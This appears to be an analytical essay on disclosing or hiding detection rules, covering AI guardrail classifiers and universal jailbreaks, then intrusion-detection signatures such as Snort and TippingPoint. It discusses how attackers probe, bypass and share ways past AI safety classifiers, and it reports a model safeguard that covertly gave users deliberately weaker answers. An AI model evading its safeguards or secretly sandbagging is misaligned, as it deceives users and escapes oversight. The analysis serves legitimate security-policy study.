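*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) includes an example constitution, or ruleset, for chemical weapons. The forbidden side consists mostly of broad headings such as acquisition and production, and refers to the public schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention for the chemicals themselves. The permitted side includes school chemistry and the properties of cleaning products. A would-be poisoner would learn very little from this that the treaty doesn't already make public. According to a footnote, the paper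 omits some details of the method "to preserve system security". The prototype that outsiders spent over 3,000 hours attacking also used a different constitution from the printed one.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version's engineering in detail. A probe, a simple detector that reads the guarded model's internal activity, checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. In a trial on live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, attackers found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions.

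The paper's main text describes the constitution only as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Readers learn how the system works and how it performed in Anthropic's tests, but not exactly which content it blocks. This is close to Kerckhoffs's division between a public design and a secret key, although a constitution is much harder to change than a key.

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report is redacted, and Anthropic says the full version contains more about company secrets, unfinished analyses and "information that could enable threat actors". That last phrase could cover both dangerous knowledge and ways to bypass the classifiers, which are different reasons for secrecy. A developer can often publish a bypass after fixing it, because the fix removes most of its value, but dangerous knowledge remains dangerous.

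The danger comes from a ruleset's details, so it can't justify keeping a classifier's purpose secret. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* publicly lists what its weapons safeguards don't try to stop, including jailbreaks that aren't universal and requests for single facts that are commonly available. For cybersecurity, IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic sorts activity into four groups, from prohibited to benign, and says how its safeguards treat each. A security engineer can use these categories to predict which work the safeguards will interfere with, and they help an attacker very little. The argument also barely applies to ordinary agent firewalls, whose rules contain no dangerous science.

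### One bypass that works everywhere

Publishing a good ruleset encourages other organisations to adopt it, and those that do then share its gaps. Suppose an attacker can develop a way past a ruleset for $20,000 and use it to steal $500 from each organisation that runs those rules. If every organisation has its own rules, the attacker spends $20,000 to steal $500. If 1,000 organisations run the same rules, the attacker steals $500,000 for the same $20,000. Publication also makes the bypass cheaper to find.

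Shared rules also expose many organisations to losses at the same time. If 1,000 organisations each have a different ruleset, and each ruleset has a 1% chance of a serious bypass each year, about ten organisations will be exposed in a typical year. If they all share one ruleset with the same 1% chance, none will be exposed in most years, but in about one year in a hundred all 1,000 will be exposed at once. The average is ten a year in both cases, but the shared failure is harder to recover from because everyone needs help from the same few experts at once.

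In guarding against weapons misuse, Anthropic worries most that a highly effective universal jailbreak will become public, because people who could never have found it could then use it. Finding one takes rare skill. In a public challenge against an earlier set of classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions, but only four managed all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. Copying someone else's method isn't always easy, though. Even those who had got past the classifiers on seven questions needed at least three more hours for the last one. An attacker may also have to adapt a bypass to reuse it against an organisation with a different configuration.

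The main reply is that the weakness comes from sharing rules, whether or not anyone publishes them. AWS keeps its patterns private, but customers who switch on the same version of its rules get the same patterns, so a gap that an attacker finds by trial and error will work against many of them. Secrecy makes the gap harder to find, but it also means fewer honest people are looking for it.

Using varied defences addresses the problem more directly. Cunningham and colleagues found that two separate classifiers tended to score the same jailbreak attempts high or low, while a probe and a classifier agreed less. Combining the probe and the classifier gave noticeably better protection than combining the two classifiers. An organisation could get some of the same benefit by adding its own rules to a shared set.

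Bianco (2026), in *Sorry, I can't help with that*, also wants organisations to choose their own guardrails, but for a different reason. He works at Talos, Cisco's security research group, and is concerned with companies that use AI agents to investigate attacks. If the model's provider controls the guardrails, the model may refuse to examine malicious material halfway through an investigation, and the delay gives the attacker time to finish. Bianco wants security teams to adjust the limits to their own threats and lift particular ones when authorised, which they can do only if they know what the limits are.

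### What buyers can't see

A vendor with excellent rules and a vendor with a dozen crude keyword patterns can give the same reason for keeping them secret. If buyers can't tell the two products apart, they have little reason to pay more for the better one, and its maker has less reason to keep improving it. Secrecy makes weak rules harder for attackers to get around, but it also keeps customers from seeing that the rules are weak and demanding stronger ones.

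Buyers already find it hard to compare guardrails. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* listed 17 products in November 2026. Five were open source or had an open-source edition, and 12 were commercial or cloud services. Agent Security Index checks each description against the vendor's website or another public source, but it marked its laboratory results as "pending" for all 17. Some vendors publish their own figures. Lasso Security, for example, says its engine makes each decision in under five milliseconds, but that doesn't show how many attacks the engine stops.

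Advocates of secrecy can fairly argue that buyers need test results more than they need the rules. Someone who reads 400 detection rules may still not know how many attacks they catch. The two papers on Constitutional Classifiers report refusal rates and the results of attacks without disclosing everything the classifiers block. But in both papers Anthropic designed the tests and reported the results. A weaker vendor could choose tests that its product passes, and a buyer who can't see the rules would struggle to spot what the tests missed.

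The open products have this problem too, since the index had no laboratory results for them. Two of the five also looked neglected. LLM Guard's maintainers had stopped work on it, and Vigil had received no new code since January 2024. But anyone can discover this, because the projects are public. Customers could keep paying for a closed product without knowing that it had gone just as long without new rules.

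### Users who get no explanation

Secrecy is hardest on people whom a guardrail blocks by mistake, and these mistakes affect some people more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26% of the much harder ones in GPQA. A classifier can therefore have a low overall error rate and still be a serious nuisance to working chemists.

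Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. When the biology classifier flags a request, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the classifier's constitution and retraining it cut these substitutions by about 85% in the company's tests. The company consulted outside experts and describes the new constitution, but hasn't published the text. It acknowledges that it blocks some requests that are very likely harmless as a safety margin, and it lists virology, toxicology and molecular design among the fields still blocked. This tells biologists that a refusal may be deliberate, but they can't read the rule behind it or argue that the rule is badly written.

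Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that another of Fable 5's safeguards made the model give deliberately weaker help with some requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page document released with the model, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. But because users couldn't tell which requests were affected, anyone doing related work had reason to distrust a poor answer.

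After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic agreed to make its hidden limits on Claude visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation for hiding them. Anthropic said visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", which takes time. Invisible ones could be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called its decision to hide the limits "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

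Anthropic may still have been right about security, even though it changed the policy. Attackers who see a refusal know that their attempt has failed, and Goldman quotes a spokesperson warning that users might see more false positives as the company refined the classifiers. But hiding the limits had a drawback unrelated to security. The limits applied to people who might be building competing models, so critics suspected a commercial motive. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Anthropic could not easily disprove this while users couldn't see when the limits applied.

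An organisation can keep a rule secret without hiding that it has acted. Most of Wikipedia's active hidden filters reject edits outright, but the editor still sees a message saying so and can report a mistake.

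## The case for graded disclosure

Publication is most useful for engines, access limits and statements of what a ruleset covers, and most harmful for exceptions and descriptions of dangerous knowledge. Advocates of graded disclosure conclude that an owner should decide separately for each part of a ruleset. The owner might publish a generic rule but withhold its exceptions, show the exceptions to an auditor but not to the public, or delay publishing the text of a new rule for a few weeks.

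Few advocates of openness have asked for everything to be disclosed. In *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, Farber (2004) forwarded to his mailing list a reader's complaint that assuming disclosure must cover "every last detail" is an oversimplification.

People who work in computer security already disclose newly found flaws in stages, a practice that Hall and colleagues say has wide support among security researchers. Detection rules are a harder case because they are still in use when their owner publishes them, whereas publishing a flaw does little harm once users have installed the fix. Extending the practice to rulesets therefore needs a further argument, which the legal scholar Peter Swire supplied in 2004.

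### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Swire, formerly the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, wanted to explain why soldiers and programmers disagree about secrecy. Soldiers say that loose lips sink ships, while programmers say there is no security through obscurity. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) concluded that "both clichés are often wrong".

His model asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* lists his names for the four combinations:

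- **Open Source:** disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little. A guardrail's engine often belongs here.
- **Military:** disclosure helps attackers a lot and defenders little, as with an exception for a nightly backup job.
- **Information Sharing:** disclosure helps both a lot. Many generic detection rules belong here, and their owners need a way to reach defenders without telling everyone.
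- **Public Domain:** disclosure helps neither much, because the information is already easy to find. An example is a rule that repeats a treaty's published list of chemicals.

Swire judges the value of secrecy by considering how a hidden defence becomes less effective with repeated attacks. His usual example is a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who sees the fall will walk around it and can tell others where it is. Hiding the pit is therefore most valuable when it works well against a first attack, there are few attacks, attackers learn little from each one (Swire calls the amount they learn *L*) and share little of what they learn, and the defender can quickly dig new pits. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire 2001), an earlier draft of the theory, reduces most of this to whether each attack is in effect a first attack.

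The draft describes a program with twelve entrances, eleven of which have traps that permanently freeze the copy being attacked. An attacker with one copy has a 1 in 12 chance of success. An attacker with plenty of copies can try each entrance in turn and will succeed after 6.5 attempts on average. The next attacker needs only one attempt if told which entrance is safe. If the designer could move the safe entrance at random after every attempt, the average would rise to 12, and a successful attacker would have nothing useful to pass on.

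Dave Aitel, of the security firm Immunity, objected that an attacker needs only one copy of a program, which they can run as often as they like. Aitel (2004) quotes Swire's reply that attackers may lack continuous access to software running on someone else's system. Similarly, an attacker can repeatedly test a copy of an agent firewall that customers install, but may lack continuous access to a classifier on a company's servers.

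Swire also distinguishes the pit from a hidden camera, which intruders can pass many times without learning that it exists. He therefore thinks openness may suit firewalls and packaged software but not intrusion detection or other surveillance, at least on security grounds. An agent guardrail can resemble either the pit or the camera. An attacker can tell that something went wrong when a rule blocks a command, but sees nothing if the rule only logs it. But the rule's owner eventually has to act on the logs, and doing so can reveal the rule. The Allies had this problem after they broke Germany's Enigma cipher, because steering a convoy away from waiting submarines might have revealed that they were reading German messages.

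### Three rulesets compared

The table applies Swire's variables to three AI guardrails, with an added row for the benefit to other defenders. Swire himself was not writing about AI guardrails.

| | Firewall rules sold to thousands of customers | One company's private exceptions | A classifier for weapons knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of secrecy on a first attack | Moderate | Strong, since outsiders don't know what is exempt | Moderate to strong |
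| Number of attacks | Very high | Usually low | High |
| Learning (*L*) | High, since an attacker can buy a copy | Low if alerts are silent | Medium, since refusals are visible but probing can cost an account |
| Sharing among attackers | Fast, and useful against every customer | Of little use elsewhere | Fast, and very harmful if a jailbreak is universal |
| Speed of altering the defence | Slow if customers must install updates | Fast, if the exempt job can change | Days to weeks, or longer |
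| Benefit to other defenders | High | Very low | High, but mostly for specialists |
| What follows | Publish the generic rules, perhaps after a delay | Keep them private and let an auditor check them | Publish the purpose and test results, and share details with vetted specialists |

The first column resembles Openfirewall, an imaginary product in Swire's draft. Many companies buy it, attackers can probe each installation repeatedly, and anyone who finds a way in can win admiration by posting it online. Hiding the rules would delay attackers only briefly. It would also make repairs harder, because the vendor would have to explain each change to thousands of customers without the explanation reaching an attacker. A vendor that runs the rules on its own servers has a better case for secrecy, since attackers can't get their own copy.

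Private exceptions have the opposite result on almost every row. Schneier on Security makes a similar point about software written for a single organisation, which outside attackers are less likely to exploit because they generally have no code to analyse. That protection ends if someone uploads the software to a shared library, just as an exceptions file would lose its protection if an employee copied it into a public code repository. Keeping exceptions private also doesn't protect against an employee who can read them, so the company still needs to limit what each exempt job can do.

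The weapons classifier is harder to place. Frequent attacks and fast sharing suggest that secrecy won't last, much as with the firewall. But Swire's draft describes a situation in which a flaw remains after defenders have fixed everything they can, so publishing alerts attackers to it without improving the defence. Some classifier weaknesses may be like this, at least until researchers find a better method. Swire's variables also leave out the danger of the text itself. That danger gives the owner a reason to withhold a detailed list of blocked topics, even if secrecy does nothing to prevent jailbreaks.

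People could reasonably fill in the table differently. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out that Swire's model ranks its factors only as high or low, and argues that *L* is harder to estimate than he allowed. Defenders who underestimate how quickly attackers are learning will keep relying on a secret that attackers already know. Swire agreed in a comment that *L* is often hard to estimate. For guardrails, this is a reason to measure how quickly testers can work out a hidden rule before relying on its secrecy.

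Swire also thought the open-source position assumed that attackers have all the relevant information, like traders in a perfectly efficient market. The blog answered that attackers need only enough information for an attack to work, though it is hard to tell how well their underground market supplies it. Swire accepted that there is less reason to withhold information if this is right.

### Anderson's equivalence result

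In 2002 Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, showed in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that, under idealised assumptions, opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally. This result seems to make the argument over publishing the rules unnecessary.

His proof uses a model of how testers find bugs. If random testing finds a particular bug at an average rate of ε per hour, the chance that the bug survives *t* hours is e^(−εt). Common bugs disappear quickly and rare ones remain. In a large program, the model puts the density of bugs with rate ε at about *k*/ε, so there are roughly as many bugs that take 100 to 1,000 hours to find as bugs that take 1,000 to 10,000. Adding up the contributions of all the surviving bugs gives the system's failure rate:

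E ≈ ∫ ε · (k/ε) · e^(−εt) dε ≈ k/t

The constant *k* depends on the quality of the original code. Doubling the testing time halves the failure rate.

Suppose hiding the code makes every bug λ times harder to find. If the defenders tested with full access and only the attackers lack it, the failure rate falls to *k*/(λ*t*). But if the defenders also tested without access, they achieved only as much in *t* hours as they would have in *t*/λ hours of open testing. That raises the failure rate by a factor of λ, which cancels the attackers' disadvantage and returns the rate to *k*/*t*.

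With *k* = 1, λ = 5 and 10,000 hours of testing, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a bug if everyone can read the code, and the same if nobody can. If only the defenders can read it, the attacker needs 50,000.

The last figure helps explain why some parts of a ruleset should be disclosed more fully than others. A company's own staff can read its exceptions even when they are secret, and no outside volunteers are testing them, so secrecy slows only attackers. When thousands of customers run the same rules, outsiders may do most of the useful testing, and secrecy slows them too. Anderson notes that a commercial product may have dozens of inside testers and tens of thousands of outside ones, whose combined effort soon matters far more.

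Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* lists the assumptions behind the result. There must be enough bugs for statistics to work, the bugs must be independent and identically distributed, testers must find them at random, and someone must fix each bug as soon as it is found. Anderson did not think real systems meet these conditions, and he wanted the theorem to draw attention to how they fall short.

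Guardrails most clearly fail to meet the last condition. In Anderson's model, a fix removes a bug with no downside. The owner of Quarry's example rule may knowingly leave a gap open because a wider window would flag more ordinary work. Retraining a classifier takes time, and customers may be slow to install new firewall rules. While a known gap stays open, publishing it helps attackers more than defenders.

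Attackers don't search at random, and they need only one gap. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker would find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spent a million hours would remove only about 0.1% of the bugs, so the attacker's bug would almost certainly still be there. A jailbreak classifier, which has to judge an enormous range of possible wordings, may be in much the same position. If so, more readers would improve it only slowly.

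A guardrail's gaps are also not independent, since a trick that works on one request often works on others. This can help either attackers or defenders, because a single repair may also close many gaps. Anderson's example shows the risk of relying on obscurity. Banks had used specialised processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years, and few outsiders had examined them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more soon followed and made the technology largely ineffective.

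A small ruleset may have too few gaps for the statistics to apply, so the equivalence result is poor evidence that publication makes no difference to guardrails.

### Leaks, delays and excuses

Graded disclosure often relies on trusted groups, which leak. If each member has an independent 1% chance of leaking a secret in a given year, a group of ten has about a 10% chance of a leak that year, and a group of 300 about 95%. The military usually guards against leaks with security clearances and classification, but Swire himself doubted that these generally suit civilian computer security. A leak can also be worse than publication for organisations outside the group, because attackers may learn the rule before those organisations do.

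Supporters of the approach can reply that a group doesn't have to keep every secret for ever. Microsoft's early-warning programme for security companies, for example, shares details of flaws shortly before the public gets them. Long-lived secrets, such as exceptions, should be shared with far fewer people, perhaps one auditor. An owner can also prepare to publish a generic rule as soon as it leaks, so that other defenders are not the last to see it.

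Delayed release may be unfair to organisations that can't afford a subscription. If paying subscribers get a new rule at once and everyone else waits a month, as happens with some Snort rules, these organisations are exposed for that month. They are also unlikely to have staff who could write a substitute.

Some evidence suggests that delay can protect people. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared software flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population, and it raised the risk of a first attack. Swire's interviews with security experts also suggested that knowledge of attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers follow someone else's script and can't fix it if a step fails.

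But this evidence concerns flaws, and a detection rule is different because it protects whoever runs it. A small organisation therefore loses more by waiting for a rule than by waiting to read about a flaw. The better reply is to delay publishing a rule's wording while still giving customers its protection. A vendor that runs its guardrail as an online service can do this by switching on the new rule for every customer the same day. This is harder with software that customers run themselves, since an attacker can buy it and examine the new rule.

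The most serious worry is that companies will use "graded" disclosure as an excuse to publish nothing useful. A company could release a page of principles and two sample rules, then say it can't release more for security reasons. Swire's 2001 draft warned that companies with monopoly power, and government agencies, tend to hide more than is best for society. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* describes a later paper in which Swire separates a company's security motive for secrecy from its wish to beat competitors, but outsiders can't easily tell which motive is at work.

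Owners can answer this by publishing by default, giving a specific reason for each part they withhold, and setting a release date for anything they mean to keep secret only temporarily. Readers could then challenge a reason that doesn't fit the part withheld. For example, "Attackers could use our backup exception" is a good reason to withhold the exception, but not to withhold the generic rule.

Release dates matter because companies delay. Anderson's team found that security vendors often kept quiet about bugs until publicity forced them to act, and he thought little might get done without the threat of eventual disclosure. Even that threat doesn't always work. His team once gave a vendor nine months before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent all nine arguing about which department was to blame. The researchers controlled that deadline, but a company that sets the release date for its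 own ruleset can postpone it, so customers have more reason to trust a date in their contract.

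## What happened when intrusion-detection signatures were shared

Long before anyone wrote rules for AI agents, makers of intrusion-detection systems (IDSs) had to decide whether to publish their own detection rules. An IDS watches network traffic or logs for signs of attack, and most look for signatures, which are written patterns of known attacks. Some makers published their signatures, some sold them early and gave them away later, and some encrypted them. The record is mostly licences, mailing-list posts and small laboratory tests, which show what went wrong under each policy and who had to deal with it, but not how many attacks publication caused or prevented.

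### Snort's readable rules

Martin Roesch wrote Snort, a small, free intrusion-detection system, when commercial ones cost thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Snort Project's *Snort Users Manual* (2006) dates his copyright from 1998, and he described the program a year later in *Snort* (1999). A Snort rule is a line of text. One of his examples raises an alert if a packet (a small unit of network data) uses the TCP protocol, is heading for a web server on the local network, and contains the address of PHF, a web program that attackers used to probe for. Anyone who reads the rule can see exactly what triggers it and can write another in a text editor.

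The main benefit was speed. To make a rule, a user ran the new attack on a test network, recorded the traffic and picked out a distinctive piece of it. Writing the rule then took minutes. When attacks on Microsoft's web server appeared on a public mailing list, Snort users had rules for them within hours, and they had rules for another attack the day it was announced. Roesch suggested that organisations with a commercial IDS could run Snort beside it to detect new attacks until their vendor covered them. He was promoting his own program and chose his own examples, but they show how much speed customers of a closed product lost if they couldn't write rules themselves.

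Roesch also described rules that rely on facts an outsider doesn't know. For example, an administrator can set an alert for any traffic to a service that the network doesn't run. An attacker who reads about this technique still doesn't know which services a particular network lacks, and may set off the alert while finding out.

### Stick and the flood of false alarms

The first well-known attack to exploit Snort's openness came in 2001. Coretez Giovanni wrote Stick, which used Snort's public rules to produce a flood of harmless packets that set off alarms. The FBI warned about the tool that March, before its release. Giovanni had planned to hold it back for a month or two so that makers of intrusion-detection systems could prepare.

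In *Fun with Packets*, Giovanni describes Stick as an attack on the people who read the alarms. Organisations employ just enough analysts for a normal day, but Stick produced more than 450 alarms in two seconds. He asks how anyone would find one real attack in a list of 60,000. If an analyst took a minute to dismiss each alarm, clearing the list would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

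Readable rules made Stick easier to build and let Giovanni update it whenever the rules changed. But he called them "good rules" and mostly blamed how Snort applied them. A TCP connection starts with a short exchange of messages called a handshake, and a data packet that arrives without one can't carry out the attack described in the rule. Snort judged each packet alone, so it raised the alarm anyway. Many commercial products had the same weakness. Internet Security Systems (ISS), which kept the rules of its RealSecure product secret, also had to release a fix for Stick.

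In *Patch for stick*, a post to Snort's mailing list, Roesch (2001) guessed that ISS hadn't repaired the underlying weakness. He thought a closed vendor could get away with programming its product to recognise quirks in Stick's packets, because attackers couldn't see which quirks it looked for. Snort's developers couldn't do that, because attackers would read the new code and change the tool. "We have to do better since we're open," he wrote, adding that this was a nuisance. Roesch was responding to an attack tool, and his remark matches advocates' claim that publication pushes designers towards controls that still work after attackers have read them.

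Checking for the handshake was the better repair, and it worked for most rules. Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer (2003), in *An Experience Developing an IDS Stimulator*, built their own tool for producing harmless packets from Snort's rules. With connection tracking switched on, Snort ignored all the forged TCP traffic, and 948 of the 1,243 rules in that version were for TCP. Tracking made no difference to the rules for UDP and ICMP, which have no handshake to check. It was also off by default, so administrators who never changed the setting stayed exposed.

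### Testing a closed product with open rules

Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer built their tool to turn each product's signatures into test traffic for all the others, not to flood anyone. They asked influential people at three vendors (Enterasys, NFR and Symantec) for their signatures, by email and in person, and offered to sign non-disclosure agreements. All three refused. Only Snort's rules were available, so the researchers could use its rules to test a closed product but not the other way round.

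For each rule, their tool built a random packet that met the rule's conditions. This traffic reliably set off the right alarm in Snort for 949 of the 1,243 rules. The researchers then sent the traffic for those 949 rules past Symantec's Net Prowler ten times. On average, Net Prowler raised an alert for about 101 of the 949, or 11%.

Net Prowler might have produced that result because it recognised that the packets were harmless, or because it had no signatures for the attacks they imitated. Anyone with Net Prowler's signatures could have checked, but the researchers didn't have them and had to run seven real attacks instead. Snort detected all seven and Net Prowler detected two, so missing signatures were the likelier explanation. Net Prowler did better than Snort on one of the two attacks it detected, because it ignored the harmless imitation and caught the real attack, while Snort raised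 an alert for both.

Seven attacks is a small sample, and the researchers chose only attacks that Snort had a rule for, so Snort's perfect score doesn't show how many attacks it missed in general. The test is more informative about Net Prowler, whose customers had only rough descriptions of its signatures and would have struggled to find these gaps themselves.

The study also found faults in Snort. For 106 rules, the test traffic triggered a different rule, because the rules overlapped and Snort reported only the first match. The researchers showed that an attacker could use this to make a serious attack look like a minor one. By the time the paper appeared, a new version of Snort reported the most specific match instead. The researchers thought a similar attack might still work in principle, and suggested a program to check every pair of rules for overlaps. With 1,243 rules there are about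 772,000 pairs, which a computer can check quickly.

Snort's openness made it possible to attack it in a new way, but it also let the researchers tell Snort's developers exactly which rules overlapped and why the engine chose the wrong one. They could tell Symantec that its product had missed five attacks, but not whether it had dropped packets, used poor signatures or made an error of logic.

### Sourcefire's licence and the 30-day wait

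Writing good rules takes skill and time. Roesch had founded Sourcefire, which sold products based on Snort and employed a research team to write rules. In March 2005, he complained in *Rules licensing changes* (Roesch, 2005) that other companies were reselling the team's rules without contributing to the cost. Under a new licence, anyone who built these rules into a commercial product or service would have to pay.

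Ordinary users could still get the rules free, five days after Sourcefire's customers. That delay had existed for years, but users could now pay to avoid it. Roesch explained a few days later that existing rules would stay under their old open-source licence. Free users had to register to get new rules on the five-day schedule, and unregistered users would get updates only with new releases of Snort, every three to six months.

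Sourcefire's problem was that competitors used its work without paying. Neither message claimed that the delay would hinder attackers, and it would have been a weak defence against them because an attacker could buy a subscription.

Demarc Security, one of the companies affected, knew of the change in advance and objected on the mailing list about an hour before Roesch announced it there. Its *Demarc Certified Open Signatures* (2005) promised free rules with no wait, and argued that one of Snort's greatest benefits, review by its community, would now suffer "an imposed arbitrary delay". Demarc sold products that used Snort, so it had its own reasons to want free rules. But its point about review was sound, because only customers could find a mistake in a new rule during the first five days.

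Guiterman (2006), in *Changes to the Sourcefire VRT Rules Subscription*, announced that the wait would grow to 30 days on 2 January 2007, and attributed the change to "contractual obligations with key partners". Early access would cost home users and students $29.99 a year. Business prices would start at $399 and depend on the number of sensors (machines running the IDS).

Sourcefire made its delay six times longer for a commercial reason. A company trying to protect people would have based the length on how quickly attackers learn from a rule, or on how long users need to install a fix. The episode is therefore poor evidence on whether delayed publication hinders attackers. It is better evidence that a company can use a delay to fund rule-writing without closing the rules altogether, because the 30-day wait was still in the licence almost two decades later.

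### From Bleeding Snort to Emerging Threats

Free users also wrote their own rules. Matt Jonkman ran Bleeding Snort, a site where volunteers contributed and improved signatures. The project was older than Sourcefire's licence, but the licence made people worry about the project's future, and some accused Sourcefire of trying to take it over. In *Sourcefire Licensing and Bleeding Snort*, Jonkman (2005) replied that he and Sourcefire were only discussing a consortium, in which Sourcefire as a company would have no say over how his project ran. He reminded users that the project would die if he drove them away.

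Volunteers still needed someone to pay for the site. In November 2007 Jonkman left the project, by then called Bleeding Edge Threats. In *I'm Leaving Bleeding Threats* (2007), he thanked a company called Sensory Networks for funding the project over the previous year. Nine days later, in *New Project News!* (2007), he announced a successor called Emerging Threats, funded indirectly by the US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation. The old site then began to fail. In *Replicating the Bleeding Rulesets* (2007), he said he would copy its rules to the new one.

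He could do this because the rules were open. If a vendor with secret rules abandons its product, its customers usually can't hand the rules to someone else. But an open licence didn't provide money to maintain the rules. Over about a year, Jonkman's work had depended on a corporate sponsor and then on research grants.

Emerging Threats now belongs to the security company Proofpoint and publishes two sets of rules. According to Emerging Threats' *Frequently Asked Questions*, rules based on Proofpoint's research go into ET Pro, which customers pay for, while rules from the community or based on community research go into ET Open, which anyone may use as they like. Cisco owns Snort, and its *Snort Subscriber Rules License Agreement (v. 3.1)* keeps the arrangement that Sourcefire began but adds a category for a few rules that free users never get.

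| Ruleset | Who can use it | Wait for free users | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snort community rules | Anyone | None | Open-source licence (GPL) |
| Snort subscriber rules | Subscribers, and registered users free | 30 days | Commercial use needs a separate licence |
| Snort's "Limited Ruleset" | Subscribers only | Never released to them | Subscribers may not pass the rules on |
| ET Open | Anyone | None | Open-source licence (BSD) |
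| ET Pro | Paying customers | No general free release | One licence for each sensor |

Some of the details would suit guardrails too. Cisco gives free users new rules 30 days after subscribers, but gives both groups corrections to existing rules at the same time, so nobody has to run a rule with a known fault for an extra month. Emerging Threats may move a rule from ET Pro to ET Open if a user independently submits one that covers the same attack, since the submission is evidence that outsiders already know about the attack. If the purpose of withholding a rule is to keep attackers from learning it, releasing it on such evidence makes more sense than releasing it on a fixed date.

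Users can also get rules in exchange for information. The *ET Pro Telemetry edition* gives users of OPNsense, a free firewall, the ET Pro rules at no charge if they share anonymised alerts. Rule-writers then learn which attacks people face, and small organisations get rules they might not have been able to afford. The same exchange would be more sensitive for AI agents, because an alert about an agent may contain part of a private conversation.

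Public rules also need maintenance. When Emerging Threats writes a rule, it can set a review after 30, 60 or 90 days, when the reviewer can keep the rule, disable it or set another review. Emerging Threats exempts rules for particular software flaws, because old flaws can remain in use for years. Users also depend on the engine that runs the rules. In October 2026 Cisco retired Snort 2 and stopped writing rules for it, as Snort's blog (2026) announced. Anyone running that version can read and copy its old rules, but has to move to Snort 3 to get Cisco's new ones.

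### TippingPoint's encrypted filters

TippingPoint, then part of the networking company 3Com, tried to keep its rules secret even from the customers who ran them. It sold an intrusion-prevention system, which blocks suspicious traffic as well as reporting it. Through its Zero Day Initiative, the company paid outside researchers for details of zero-day flaws, which the software's maker hadn't yet fixed. It then sent customers encrypted rules, called filters, to protect them until the flaws were fixed.

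Graham and Maynor (2007), in *A Simpler Way of Finding 0day*, showed that they could decrypt a customer's copy of TippingPoint's filters and learn enough to find the unfixed flaws. They ran Errata Security and had previously worked at ISS, a competitor of TippingPoint. Their paper lists three flaws for which TippingPoint sent out filters before the software's maker released a fix. By the paper's dates, the gaps were roughly four, eight and nine months.

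Graham told the news site Dark Reading that at least two hacking groups had already written attacks with help from one filter, for a flaw from a well-known contest to break into Apple laptops. Dark Reading's *Black Hat* cites no other source for this. Graham later recalled that the FBI had tried to stop the talk on national security grounds, and that he and Maynor went ahead because they believed Chinese hackers were already reading the filters.

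TippingPoint temporarily withdrew the zero-day filters and made their storage and delivery more secure. It then resumed offering them and let customers choose whether to receive them. Terri Forslof, who managed the company's response to security problems, said that anyone could reverse-engineer a product with such filters, but that customers agreed early protection was worth the risk.

TippingPoint's customers might well think the risk was worthwhile, because the filter protected them. The people at greatest risk used the same software without TippingPoint's product. If an attacker learned about a flaw from a filter, these people would have no protection until the software's maker released a fix, and nobody had asked them whether the risk was worthwhile.

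The harm in this case came from what the filters revealed about other companies' software. An ordinary Snort rule for a well-known attack reveals much less, since attackers already know the attack. Graham and Maynor also looked at antivirus signatures, many of which vendors barely protected, and found nothing useful in them because they only identify existing malware. The most dangerous rules to disclose were those for flaws that had no fix yet.

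Secrecy also failed to keep attackers from evading the rules. In *Reverse Engineering of Network Signatures*, Mutz, Kruegel and colleagues (2005) worked out several of the hidden rules in ISS's RealSecure from a trial copy that anyone could download, and got a real attack past both RealSecure and Snort. They concluded that closed signatures gave only limited protection. Secrecy did slow them down, because analysing RealSecure's rules took much more work than reading Snort's. They studied only a few rules in one closed product.

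Graham and Maynor drew a similar lesson for Snort, arguing that its openness was "less of a disadvantage" if hackers could read closed rules too. Critics had long said that a closed vendor, unlike an open one, could protect its customers against unannounced flaws without revealing them to hackers.

### Rules shared under contract

Even Snort came to have secret rules. When Nathan (2010) asked on the mailing list why some source files were missing, Brian Caswell of Sourcefire replied that contracts restricted what the company could disclose about certain flaws. Sourcefire gave users those rules only in compiled form, which computers can run but people can't easily read. Joel Esler, who looked after Snort's community for Sourcefire, thought the company had shipped only one such rule in two years, for a zero-day flaw it had reported to the software's maker.

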